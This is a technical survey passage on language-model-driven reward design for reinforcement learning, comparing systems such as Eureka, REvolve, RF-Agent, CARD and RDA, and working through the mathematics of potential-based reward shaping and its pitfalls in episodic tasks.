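REvolve, which Hazra and colleagues introduced in 2025, is modeled on biological evolution. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, it keeps several separate populations of rewards, called islands. To produce a new reward, it picks parents from one island, favoring those with higher fitness. The language model then either changes one parent or combines parts of two.

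The new reward joins the island if its fitness is at least the island's average. For example, if the island's rewards have fitness values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a new reward with 0.45 is admitted even though a better one already exists, because it may later contribute a useful component. Parents always come from the same island, so an early success on one island can't dominate the whole search.

REvolve is meant for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to express as a number. In the original version, people compare pairs of videos, and the system converts their choices into ratings with the Elo method used for chess players. The comparisons described below use an automated version, which takes its fitness scores from the benchmark instead of from people's choices.

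RF-Agent, the system of Gao and colleagues, stores every reward it has trained in a tree. Each reward is linked to the earlier one it came from, and the tree also stores the idea behind the design, the fitness and the training report. To decide where to continue, RF-Agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

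(Q − Qmin) / (Qmax − Qmin) + λ · (√(2 · log(Np + 1) / Nc) + v).

Q reflects the fitness of the reward at that point and of the rewards derived from it, and the first fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1. Np and Nc count how often the search has visited the parent and the branch, so the square root is large for rarely visited branches. The term v comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce expert behaviour. It helps early in the search, when every reward may have a fitness near zero and Q can't be used to rank them. The weight λ shrinks as the search proceeds.

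Suppose one branch has a rescaled fitness of 1 after eight visits, another has 0.5 after a single visit, and v is the same for both, so it can be ignored. With λ = 1, the values are 1 + 0.76 = 1.76 and 0.5 + 2.15 = 2.65, so RF-Agent explores the weaker branch. With λ = 0.2, they are 1.15 and 0.93, so it continues with the stronger one. These λ values are illustrative.

At the chosen point, RF-Agent asks the language model for five kinds of revision:

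- add, remove or change a component;
- adjust only the weights;
- take over components from some of the best rewards found anywhere in the tree;
- review the sequence of revisions that led to this reward and improve on it;
- write a reward whose structure differs from existing ones.

RF-Agent trains a policy under each new reward and updates Q along the path back to the root. If a mediocre reward leads to a good revision, its own Q rises, so the search is more likely to return to that part of the tree.

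| | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What guides the next revisions | The best reward of the last round | Several populations of rewards | A tree of all trained rewards |
| Where the next revision starts | From that one reward | From one or two parents, preferably fit ones | From a branch that scored well or has had few visits |

Gao and colleagues compared the three systems on 17 tasks, giving each the same number of candidates. On seven Isaac tasks with GPT-4o, the average normalised scores were 2.68 for RF-Agent, 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka. Much of RF-Agent's lead comes from the cabinet task, where the expert's fitness was 0.11 and RF-Agent's fitness of 0.79 became a normalised score of 10.7. Without that task, the averages calculated from the published fitness values are about 1.34 for RF-Agent, 1.11 for REvolve and 1.19 for Eureka.

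RF-Agent's advantage was clearer with a weaker language model, GPT-4o-mini. For the running humanoid, RF-Agent's reward led to a speed of 5.91, close to the expert's 5.89, while Eureka and REvolve reached 3.29 and 3.12. On three of the ten two-handed tasks, including stacking blocks, Eureka and REvolve achieved less than half the expert's success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it. A more careful search may help most when the model's individual proposals are poor.

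*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate prompts for proposing novel designs, making cautious repairs and combining good rewards. All three prompts draw on a shared pool of the five best rewards so far.

### A comparison under equal conditions

Each of these papers reports that its own system performs best. The systems use different language models, tasks and numbers of candidates, and researchers know best how to set up their own method. BIRD was built to remove some of these differences. In its main comparison, Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and for each task, all methods used the same learning algorithm. Nearly every search ran five rounds of eight candidates.

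The comparison covered 21 tasks from four collections. In the MuJoCo tasks, simple simulated bodies run, swim or balance. In Meta-World, a robot arm handles objects on a table. In Assistax, a robot assists a person, for example by scratching an itch, and in HumanoidBench a humanoid walks and crawls. The six methods were Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, RDA and R*. R* extends Eureka by swapping components between stored rewards and adjusting their weights automatically.

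REvolve did best overall and fell behind only on HumanoidBench, where RDA came first. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. RDA's results varied most on Assistax and HumanoidBench, probably because it relies on images, which don't show well whether a robot is touching a patient's arm correctly.

BIRD also weakens one objection to the Eureka study, that it selected rewards and graded policies by the same measure. On three of the four collections, the supervised methods selected rewards using the reward function supplied with the task, but the researchers graded the final policies by a different measure. On Meta-World, the same measure served both purposes.

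The results contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who found that RF-Agent clearly outperformed REvolve. However, the equal conditions in this comparison did not suit every method equally well. BIRD cut RF-Agent from eleven rounds to five, which left little time for its search tree to grow, whereas Gao and colleagues had allowed it 512 candidates on the two-handed tasks. BIRD also cut REvolve from thirteen islands to three. The stronger language model may also have reduced the benefit of a clever search. The comparison is therefore most informative for short searches with a recent model.

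### Design choices that help

The BIRD paper then tested 30 individual design choices, some from published methods and some new, by adding each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. Across nine tasks from Meta-World and MuJoCo, only four of the choices clearly helped.

One choice was to score the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy. Policies sometimes get worse late in training, so scoring the final one can make a good reward look bad. Selecting the policy this way does not require knowing the fitness.

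Another was to select candidates by task success, which is unsurprising because Meta-World also grades the result that way. The remaining two concern the prompt, which worked better when it summarised the feedback for the language model and included the last four turns of the exchange with it.

The other 26 choices had small or uncertain effects. They include feedback on individual reward components, which mattered a lot in Eureka's own tests, and the division into islands, which is used by REvolve, the strongest published method. An unclear effect on nine tasks does not prove that a choice is useless. Feedback on components made the most difference for complex robots, and the nine tasks include neither humanoids nor robot hands. Claude Opus 5 may also need less help than GPT-4 did in 2023. With 30 choices tested, one of the four successes could also be due to chance.

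To find out whether simple choices add up, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 variants on four Meta-World tasks. The final version, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA:

- the language model describes its design idea before writing the code;
- the system scores the policy from its best point in training;
- the judging model gives a continuous rating;
- it sees data on the simulator's state as well as images;
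- a new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

The last of these prevents the drift that can occur in Eureka's search. ERA-S differs only in ranking candidates by a measure supplied with the task instead of the judging model's rating.

ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second in pairwise comparisons across all 21 tasks. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA, but the researchers don't claim a clear lead for ERA-U over REvolve. The order stayed the same when they left out every task they had used during development. One of the two ERA versions had the highest average on 13 tasks, and an older method did on seven. Every method solved the remaining task perfectly.

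ERA-U doesn't use the benchmark score while it searches for a reward, but the researchers used that score to choose among the 24 variants, so the recipe still depends partly on it. They present both versions as evidence that simple choices can work well, not as finished methods. The ranking is also based only on benchmark scores, and when two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents, some high-scoring behaviour looked unnatural to them.

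### Why later rounds bring less

In BIRD's tests, most methods improved less with each additional round. BIRD attributes this to the form of the rewards. Most generated programs are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the weights, which often leaves the agent's best action unchanged in most states. For example, doubling every weight doubles all the Q-values and does not change which policies are optimal. Adding a new component can make a bigger difference, so RF-Agent explicitly prompts the language model to change the reward's structure.

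Improvement would slow somewhat even if the revisions never became smaller. If every round produced candidates of the same average quality, the second round would have a one-in-two chance of containing the best reward so far, and the fifth round only one in five. For the best reward to keep improving at a steady rate, the revisions have to get better from round to round.

How much rounds of revision help depends on how much there is left to gain. BIRD ran Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks with 16 candidates, split in different ways, from one large round to many small ones. The split made no difference on seven tasks. On the other three, where a robot arm opens a drawer, inserts a peg or picks up and places an object, a single round of 16 did worst. With 80 candidates, starting with large rounds and ending with small ones worked about as well as the reverse.

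Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their own system on a task where two robot hands take the cap off a pen. The success rate was 39% after one round of 16 candidates, 65% after three rounds, 90% after five and 92% after seven.

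## How much human work is saved, and what it costs instead

Without a language model, people have to train a policy, score it, revise the reward and repeat. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the practitioners polled design rewards by trial and error, and that 89% call their own rewards sub-optimal. A language model can take over much of this work. But the search may involve training hundreds of policies for a single task, and people still have to supply the simulator and usually the fitness measure.

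### Tuning by hand

Published papers rarely show how much tuning went into a reward. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and wrote to some of the research teams for details. Eight teams explained how they had arrived at their reward, and their methods were much the same. They started with a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent drove to their satisfaction.

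Adjusting a reward by trial and error can overfit it, a problem that Booth and colleagues also identify. The designer changes the reward until one learning algorithm behaves well after a certain amount of training, but the same reward may work less well with another algorithm or a longer training run. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train for longer once they have settled on a reward. They add that a comparison of learning algorithms favours whichever one the designer used while tuning the reward.

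They accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping reward that is kept separate from the task's own reward, because tuning it doesn't change the task. A designer may also change the reward after watching the agent and realising that the task itself requires something different.

Automated reward design can still overfit. A search that keeps the best of several hundred rewards fits its choice to one algorithm and one training length, perhaps more closely than a person would.

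### What the model takes over

In a system like Eureka, the work is divided roughly as follows:

| Step | Language model and search program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the task | – | Write the instruction |
| Describing the environment | Pick out the relevant variables | Build the simulator and give access to its state |
| Writing the reward | Choose terms, weights and conditions | – |
| Handling coding errors | Discard, repair or regenerate the code | – |
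| Training | Train a policy under each candidate | Choose the learning algorithm and its settings |
| Scoring | Apply the fitness measure | Define the fitness measure |
| Revising | Change terms and weights after each round | – |
| Accepting the result | – | Watch the behaviour and decide |

Handling errors takes more work than it may seem. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how often generated reward programs fail to run. With Text2Reward's prompt and no repairs, 48% of the programs failed, compared with 17% with Eureka.

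How much work remains depends mostly on the fitness measure. For lifting a cube, a test of the cube's height is enough. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on people outside the car. Someone has to measure all of these and decide how much each one counts, which is much of the hard part of reward design. Passengers, manufacturers and pedestrians may disagree about how much each should count.

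Even a simple measure can take some work to implement. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) wanted to score two simulated robots by their forward speed. The released version of Eureka used a different measure, based on a variable missing from the code shown to the language model, so they had to rewrite the measure using internal parts of the simulator.

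The instruction also has to be written carefully. In the same experiments, Eureka almost completely failed on a task where the instruction was to open a cabinet door but success was measured by how far a drawer had opened. Cardenoso and Caarls blame the failure on a mismatch between the stated objective and the source code that the model received.

No study described here measured how many hours of human work a system saved. The papers report training runs, queries and scores, so the saving is inferred from the steps that no longer need a person. This inference is reasonable for writing and debugging code but less certain for a whole project, because people may spend some of the saved time describing the environment, defining success and checking videos. Manual tuning also includes time spent waiting for an agent to train, when the designer can do something else.

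### The training bill

Eureka runs five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, which implies up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 policy trainings for one reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a full budget of 40 trainings per search, a tenth of Eureka's five-search total.

Sun and colleagues' training times give an idea of what this means on modest hardware. They used a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, with eight processor cores. One training took about half an hour on tasks from Meta-World, and 4.1 hours on their slowest task, in which a robot with two arms pushes a chair. At those speeds, the searches would take this long if the trainings ran one after another:

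| Number of trainings | At 0.5 hours each | At 4.1 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (one search with BIRD's full budget) | 20 hours | 7 days |
| 80 (one Eureka search) | 40 hours | 14 days |
| 400 (five Eureka searches) | 8 days | 68 days |

The original experiments used other tasks and simulators, so these are not their running times. Ma and colleagues ran their searches in Isaac Gym, which simulates physics on graphics processors. This hardware can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, which makes hundreds of training runs practical. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained each policy for a tabletop task on 50 million steps, spread over 2,048 copies of the environment, or about 24,400 steps per copy. For humanoid robots they used 10 million steps and 16 copies, or 625,000 steps per copy. A designer with only one physical robot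 can't divide up the training.

Developing a search method requires additional training runs, though only once. Most of the 24 variants that led to ERA-U had a reduced limit of 24 to 30 runs per search. Even with a single search per variant on each of the four tasks, that is at least 24 × 4 × 24 = 2,304 training runs.

Queries to the language model are a separate expense. Sun and colleagues counted about 663,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) for one Eureka search. Their count covers 96 queries rather than 80 because they add an initial batch to the five rounds of revision.

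### Training fewer candidates

Sun and colleagues' system, CARD, used about 14,200 tokens, roughly a fiftieth as many as Eureka. It writes one reward function and revises it twice, so a search produces three reward functions and needs at most three training runs. On 12 robot-arm tasks, it matched or beat Eureka's success rate.

CARD's ranking test can also avoid some training runs. If a revised reward ranks earlier successful attempts above failed ones less than 80% of the time, CARD skips the training and sends the ranking to the language model for another revision. On a task where the robot unlocks a door, the first revision made no difference. After feedback from this test, the model added a large reward for success, and the success rate rose considerably.

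The paper doesn't report how many trainings the test avoided, but it can avoid at most two per search, because CARD writes three rewards and always trains on the first, when it has no recordings yet. Nearly all of the saving compared with Eureka comes from writing three rewards instead of 80. On these tasks, most of Eureka's candidates were apparently unnecessary. A third revision helped on some of the harder tasks but made the result considerably worse on two others.

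The test can also pass a reward that favours failure. Successful attempts are often shorter, because the episode ends when the robot completes the task, so CARD compares the average reward per step. But the agent maximises the discounted sum. Suppose a successful attempt lasts 50 steps and earns 0.8 per step, while a failed one lasts 500 steps and earns 0.5 per step. The successful attempt has the higher average, so the reward passes. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Sun and colleagues used for Meta-World, the successful attempt is worth about 32 and the failed one about 50, so the agent would do better to leave the task unfinished.

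*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to get more out of each training run by reusing parts of earlier rewards. In Eureka, a useful term is lost if the language model drops it while rewriting the program. MLREF instead stores every term as a named module in a pool. Each round, the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules, and the system combines up to five of them into a weighted sum.

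The weights depend partly on the model's judgement and partly on how closely each module's value followed the agent's performance during training. If all of a round's rewards do clearly worse than the best one so far, MLREF returns to the previous pool. Each pool is for a single task, so a module that works for one robot saves no work on the next.

Liu and colleagues ran MLREF three times per task, each time with nine rounds of three candidates. That makes 81 trainings, against 80 for Eureka, so any saving would have to appear as better rewards from about the same number of trainings. On seven Isaac Gym tasks, the average normalised score was 3.29 for MLREF, 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. On ten tasks with two robot hands, average performance was 0.708 for MLREF and 0.664 for Eureka, although MLREF came first on only two of them.

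MLREF's lead on the Isaac tasks depends on the cabinet task, as RF-Agent's did in its own tests. MLREF's fitness of 0.997 on that task becomes a normalised score of almost 14. Without that task, the averages calculated from the published values are about 1.56 for MLREF and 1.64 for Eureka. MLREF also needs several queries per round, because the model reflects on the results, plans the changes, writes the code and proposes weights in separate steps.

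All three systems in this comparison saved computation by keeping the trial runs short. Each trial run lasted 3,000 epochs, or rounds of learning, while the final policies trained for 20,000, so the 81 trial runs together took about as much computation as 12 full ones. The drawback is the kind of overfitting that Knox and colleagues describe, since a reward that looks best after a short run may not be best after a long one. Liu and colleagues saw this when they removed parts of MLREF, as the reduced versions often chose rewards that scored well during the search but did worse in the final test.

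### Doing without a fitness measure

The remaining two systems are designed to save human work rather than training runs. In Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt, the language model devises the fitness measure. Given a written description of the robot and the task, the model proposes something to measure, such as average forward speed, and writes a program that calculates it from the recorded states and actions. It does this three times, and in every round LEARN-Opt selects the best candidate by a vote among the three programs.

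Cardenoso and Caarls's system doesn't need a hand-written measure or the environment's source code as an input. But they still had to write descriptions of the environment that list every action and observation, the starting state and the conditions that end an episode. They adapted these from public documentation and filled in details by reading the simulator's source code.

They ran LEARN-Opt ten times on each of five tasks. On all five, the average run produced a reward that did worse than the simulator's original one when they trained new policies on it. Eureka's average run did worse as well. Both systems used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, but the averages were also mostly below the original reward when LEARN-Opt used other models. For the four-legged Ant, the average forward speeds were:

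| Reward | Speed | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| LEARN-Opt with its own measures | 5.30 | 2.50 |
| LEARN-Opt with a hand-written measure | 7.01 | 0.41 |
| Original reward | 7.04 | – |

On this task, the search worked better and much more reliably when a person wrote one line of mathematics to define success. The benefit was smaller on some other tasks, and on the simplest one, balancing a pole on a cart, the hand-written measure didn't help on average.

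The best of the ten runs beat the original reward on four of the five tasks, so Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running the search several times. With five rounds of eight candidates, ten runs take about 400 trainings, as many as Eureka's original settings require. They also used the hand-written measure to identify the best run. A user without such a measure would need another way to choose among the ten results, which Cardenoso and Caarls didn't test.

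Cardenoso and Caarls also found signs of overfitting. During each search, they fixed the seed, the number that determines the random events in training. On the cabinet task, policies trained with this seed kept the drawer open 36% of the time on average, but with four new seeds the figure fell to 15%. A user who only wants one good policy can keep the one from the search, but one who wants to train on the reward again gets worse results than the search suggests.

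RDA, the system of Lee and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to rate every subtask between 0 and 1 and explain each rating. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average rating and uses the explanations to revise both the reward and the wording of the subtasks.

In one example, a humanoid had to push a package with its hands but leaned against it with its torso. The package reached the goal, so checking only for success would not have revealed the problem. After the vision-language model identified the weak contact, RDA changed the reward to count the package's forward movement only while both hands touched it.

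People still wrote the instructions for the humanoid tasks. RDA also saved no training runs over Eureka in the comparison, because both had the same computing budget. Each search ran for five rounds, with four candidates per round for tabletop tasks (20 training runs) and eight for humanoid tasks (40). On the four humanoid tasks, RDA scored higher than Eureka for following the instruction (0.70 against 0.47) but completed the task less often (42% against 52%). On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA was slightly ahead on both measures.

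GPT-5 guided the search, and GPT-4.1 then rated videos of the final policies to score how well they followed the instruction. The two models may make some of the same mistakes, and visual judgements can be unreliable when success depends on things like contact force. The scores are therefore weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

Lee and colleagues also tested how far they could reduce the number of trainings. They varied the number of candidates per round on two tasks, plugging in a charger and delivering the package:

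| Candidates per round | Trainings in five rounds | Success rate | Score for following the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 10 | 51% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 20 | 90% | 0.74 |
| 8 | 40 | 100% | 0.84 |

Going from 20 training runs to 40 raised success much less than going from 5 to 10, but it still improved how well the robot followed the instruction. Lee and colleagues suggest that the language model could check its own rewards before training, to avoid a full run with a poor one.

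## When an added reward changes the optimal policy

A designer can recognise some poor rewards before training, because the reward and the MDP together determine which behaviour is optimal. A classic mistake is to reward progress in a way that lets the agent collect the same reward repeatedly.

### A bonus the agent can collect repeatedly

In the corridor with cells s0 and s1 and goal g, entering g earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward b each time the agent enters s1. The agent has to pass through s1 to reach g, but it can also turn back to s0 and enter s1 again to collect another b.

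An agent in s1 can move right and end the episode with a reward of 1. If it walks back and forth forever instead, it earns nothing on the first step, b on the second, nothing on the third, and so on. The discounted return is

γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb / (1 − γ²) = 0.9b / 0.19.

With b = 0.5 this comes to 2.37, so an agent that maximises its reward never enters the goal. With b = 0.2 it comes to 0.95, so entering the goal still earns more reward.

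To find the threshold, consider a single trip to s0 and back. It delays the goal by two steps, which lowers the goal's value from 1 to γ² = 0.81, and it brings in γb. The trip is worthwhile if γb is greater than 1 − γ², or

b > (1 − γ²) / γ.

The threshold is 0.211 for γ = 0.9 but only 0.020 for γ = 0.99, because later rewards are then discounted much less. A bonus of 0.1 leaves the optimal policy unchanged at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 it makes the loop worth 4.97, almost five times as much as the goal. A designer who raises γ to give distant goals more weight therefore also makes loops more attractive. Without discounting, any positive bonus changes the optimal policy.

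A bonus below the threshold can still make the task harder. In the original problem, going right in s1 is worth 1, and going left once before heading for the goal is worth 0.81. With b = 0.2, going left is worth 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.9) = 0.99. Going right is still best, but by only 0.01 instead of 0.19, so an agent with only rough estimates of the Q-values could easily rank the two actions wrongly.

In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, it collected the reward while heading roughly towards the goal for half the circle,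 then headed away for the other half without a penalty.

A lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues illustrates the problem with a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 in total and a step back still gives -1. The agent can then step forward and back forever, gaining 1 each time, and its total reward will eventually exceed any finite reward for reaching the goal.

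The remedy is to subtract 3 for every step back as well. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues turned this refund into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that indicates how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s' is

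F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Under F, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. A policy is optimal under R + F if and only if it is optimal under R, for any transition probabilities and any R. The proof is simplest when γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded, and the interaction never ends.

Suppose the agent passes through states with potentials Φ0, Φ1, Φ2 and so on. Over the first N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

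(γΦ1 − Φ0) + γ(γΦ2 − Φ1) + γ²(γΦ3 − Φ2) + … = γ^N ΦN − Φ0.

The sum telescopes because the agent gains γΦ1 on entering the second state and loses the same amount on leaving it. Later potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only the first and last. As N grows, γ^N shrinks towards zero, and so does the term containing the last potential. Shaping therefore changes the return by −Φ0, which depends only on where the agent started.

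Since this is true of every path, it is also true of the average over paths when chance plays a part. For any policy that the agent follows after its first action,

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q' is the Q-value under R + F. All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order stays the same.

Ng and colleagues reached the same result through the Bellman equation. If one subtracts Φ(s) from both sides and moves γΦ(s') into the reward, the equation becomes

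Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = [R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ · max over a' of [Q(s', a') − Φ(s')].

The first bracket is the shaped reward, so the equation is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, with Q − Φ in place of Q.

In the corridor, let Φ(s1) = 0.5 and let the other potentials be 0. Moving from s0 to s1 now earns an extra 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, almost as much as the bonus of 0.5 that caused the loop, but leaving s1 in either direction adds −0.5. Entering the goal from s1 is therefore worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each round trip from s1 to s0 and back is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.095, so repeating it forever is worth −0.095 / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.5. Entering the goal is worth 1 more than looping, as in the original problem, where the goal was worth 1 and the loop 0.

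The optimal Q-values of all four actions show the difference between a plain bonus and a potential:

| Reward | s0, left | s0, right | s1, left | s1, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original R | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| R + bonus of 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| R + bonus of 0.5 | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.37 | 1.00 |
| R + potential-based shaping | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

With the potential, both values for s1 are 0.5 lower than in the original problem, and the gap between them is still 0.19.

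*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares the potential to height in a landscape. The energy it takes to lift something up a hill depends only on the heights at the start and the end. Similarly, the total shaping reward along a path depends only on the path's first and last states and, because of discounting, its length.

The formula for Q' holds for every policy, not only optimal ones. If a policy's return from some state is 0.1 below the best possible under R, its return from that state under R + F is also 0.1 below the best possible. This matters because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy.

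The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, warn that a badly chosen potential can hinder training. If Φ(s1) were −0.5 in the corridor, the agent would lose 0.45 whenever it stepped into s1, and at first it would learn to avoid the only route to the goal. Going right would still be optimal in both cells, but the agent would have to explore to learn this.

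### Shaping rewards of any other form

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F does not have the potential-based form, there is some MDP with the same states and actions in which adding F changes which policies are optimal. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes the potential-based form as "necessary and sufficient" for keeping the optimal policy. That is correct for a guarantee that has to cover all MDPs, but an individual task may keep its optimal policies under a shaping reward of another form.

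The bonus in the corridor is an example, since no potential function can produce it. Walking into the wall in s0 leaves the agent in s0 with no shaping reward, so γΦ(s0) − Φ(s0) = 0 and Φ(s0) must be 0. Stepping from s1 to s0 brings no shaping reward either, so Φ(s1) must also be 0. Then the step from s0 to s1 would have a shaping reward of 0 instead of b.

The converse therefore applies to a bonus of any size, including b = 0.2, which leaves the optimal policy in this corridor unchanged. Lowering the reward at the goal from 1 to 0.9 gives an MDP where the same bonus changes the optimal policy, because the loop is worth 0.95. A potential-based reward would have preserved the optimal policy there too.

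Jenner and colleagues showed that knowing which moves are impossible in an environment usually doesn't make more shaping rewards safe. In a grid world, for instance, the designer may know that the agent can't move diagonally or pass through certain walls. Even if the guarantee only has to cover environments without those moves, potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition. Their proof assumes that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, separate actions could lead to them, so that the agent may be able to choose between them.

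A designer who fully knows a task can choose from more reward changes that preserve its optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes the complete set of these changes for a given task. In the corridor, that set includes every bonus from 0 up to the threshold of 0.211. But calculating the threshold required the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the reward at the goal. A designer who knows all of these for a small problem can calculate the optimal policy directly and doesn't need shaping. For a robot with many joints, nobody can normally calculate either the threshold or the optimal policy.

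### Potentials at the end of an episode

In the proof, the term γ^N ΦN vanishes because the interaction goes on forever. Most tasks for reinforcement learning end, at a goal, after a failure or at a time limit. The term then stays in the sum, and the agent can influence it through where and when it finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return of an episode with N steps as

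shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

Suppose the corridor has a side exit in s1 that ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. The goal is worth twice as much, so the agent should ignore the exit. As before, Φ(s1) = 0.5 and Φ(g) = 0. The designer considers the exit promising and gives it a potential of 1. With shaping, leaving by the exit is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.9, and entering the goal is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The agent takes the exit, even though every shaping reward follows the formula.

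Grześ's own example is more extreme. One final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and another gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the agent receives a shaped reward of 100 + 10γ for entering the first state and 1,000γ for entering the second. It chooses the second for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Setting the potential of every final state to zero solves this problem. In the corridor, the exit is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the goal 0.5, which restores the original difference. Grześ writes that Ng and colleagues dealt with shaping rewards for actions taken in a goal state but did not consider the goal's potential, which affects the reward for stepping into the goal.

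Setting the whole shaping reward for the last step to zero, as Grześ had earlier suggested, does not work, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the sum. The last step has to subtract that potential. Suppose one path leads through a state with a potential of 1 to an exit worth 0.5, and another through a state with a potential of 0 to a goal worth 1. Both paths take two steps from a starting state whose potential is 0. With γ = 0.9 and no shaping on the last step, the first path is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35 and the second only 0.9.

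That final penalty can look like a mistake in a training log. With Φ(s1) = 0.5, an agent gets a shaping reward of −0.5 when it reaches the goal. A designer who removes the penalty because it seems to punish success also loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Shaping can also change the optimal policy when there is only one final state. If every state in the corridor has a potential of −2, including the goal, the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 on every step. From s1, finishing earns 1.2, but walking back and forth forever earns 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. Adding the same constant to all potentials doesn't affect the best policy in a task that never ends, but in a task that can end, it may reward the agent for prolonging the episode or, with the opposite sign, for cutting it short.

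Time limits are easy to overlook because they can stop an episode in an ordinary state. Suppose Φ(s1) = 5, the agent starts in s1, and the simulator stops every episode after ten steps. An agent that walks back and forth ends in s1, which adds 0.9¹⁰ × 5 = 1.74 to its return. Entering the goal adds only 1. Both plans include the same −5 from the starting state, so the agent does better to wait for the time limit. Grześ's rule also covers this case. It treats the state where an episode stops as having zero potential for that episode, and the state can keep its normal potential in all others.

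### Leaving out the discount factor

Another common-looking formula for progress is Φ(s') − Φ(s), without the γ. It is correct when the task itself has no discounting. Otherwise it differs from the proper shaping reward on every step:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The extra term, (1 − γ)Φ(s'), rewards the agent for every step it spends in a state with a high potential. At γ = 0.99 the term is 1% of the potential, but it can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

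To see the effect in the corridor, let Φ(s1) = 3 and the other potentials 0, and give the agent an additional action in s1 that keeps it where it is. Its plans from s1 then have these values, with γ = 0.9:

| Plan from s1 | Original reward | With γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | With Φ(s') − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Stay forever | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Walk back and forth forever | 0 | −3 | −1.58 |

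The correct formula lowers all three values by 3. Without γ, staying has no penalty, while entering the goal loses a potential of 3 and earns a reward of only 1, so the agent stays in s1. Removing the extra action doesn't solve the problem, because walking back and forth is also better than finishing.

A small error, like a small bonus, may do no harm. If Φ(s1) were 0.5, entering the goal would be worth 0.5 and staying would be worth 0. In this corridor, the error matters once Φ(s1) exceeds the reward at the goal.

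Rewards for approaching a target often have this form. A program that gives a reward equal to the old distance minus the new distance uses Φ(s) = −distance and leaves out γ. This omission adds a small penalty to every step that ends away from the target. The penalty generally pushes the agent in the right direction, but it also penalizes a long detour around an obstacle more than the original task does.

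Specialists have made subtler mistakes with the same cancellation. Later researchers extended the method to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state, so that a designer can recommend an action directly. The new Q-value is then Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the actions in a state can lose different amounts. Suppose the designer recommends going right in s1 by giving it a potential of 0.5, and gives going left a potential of 0. The Q-value of going right falls from 1 to 0.5, while that of going left stays at 0.81, so the recommended action looks worse. To choose correctly, the agent has to add the potential back before it compares the actions.

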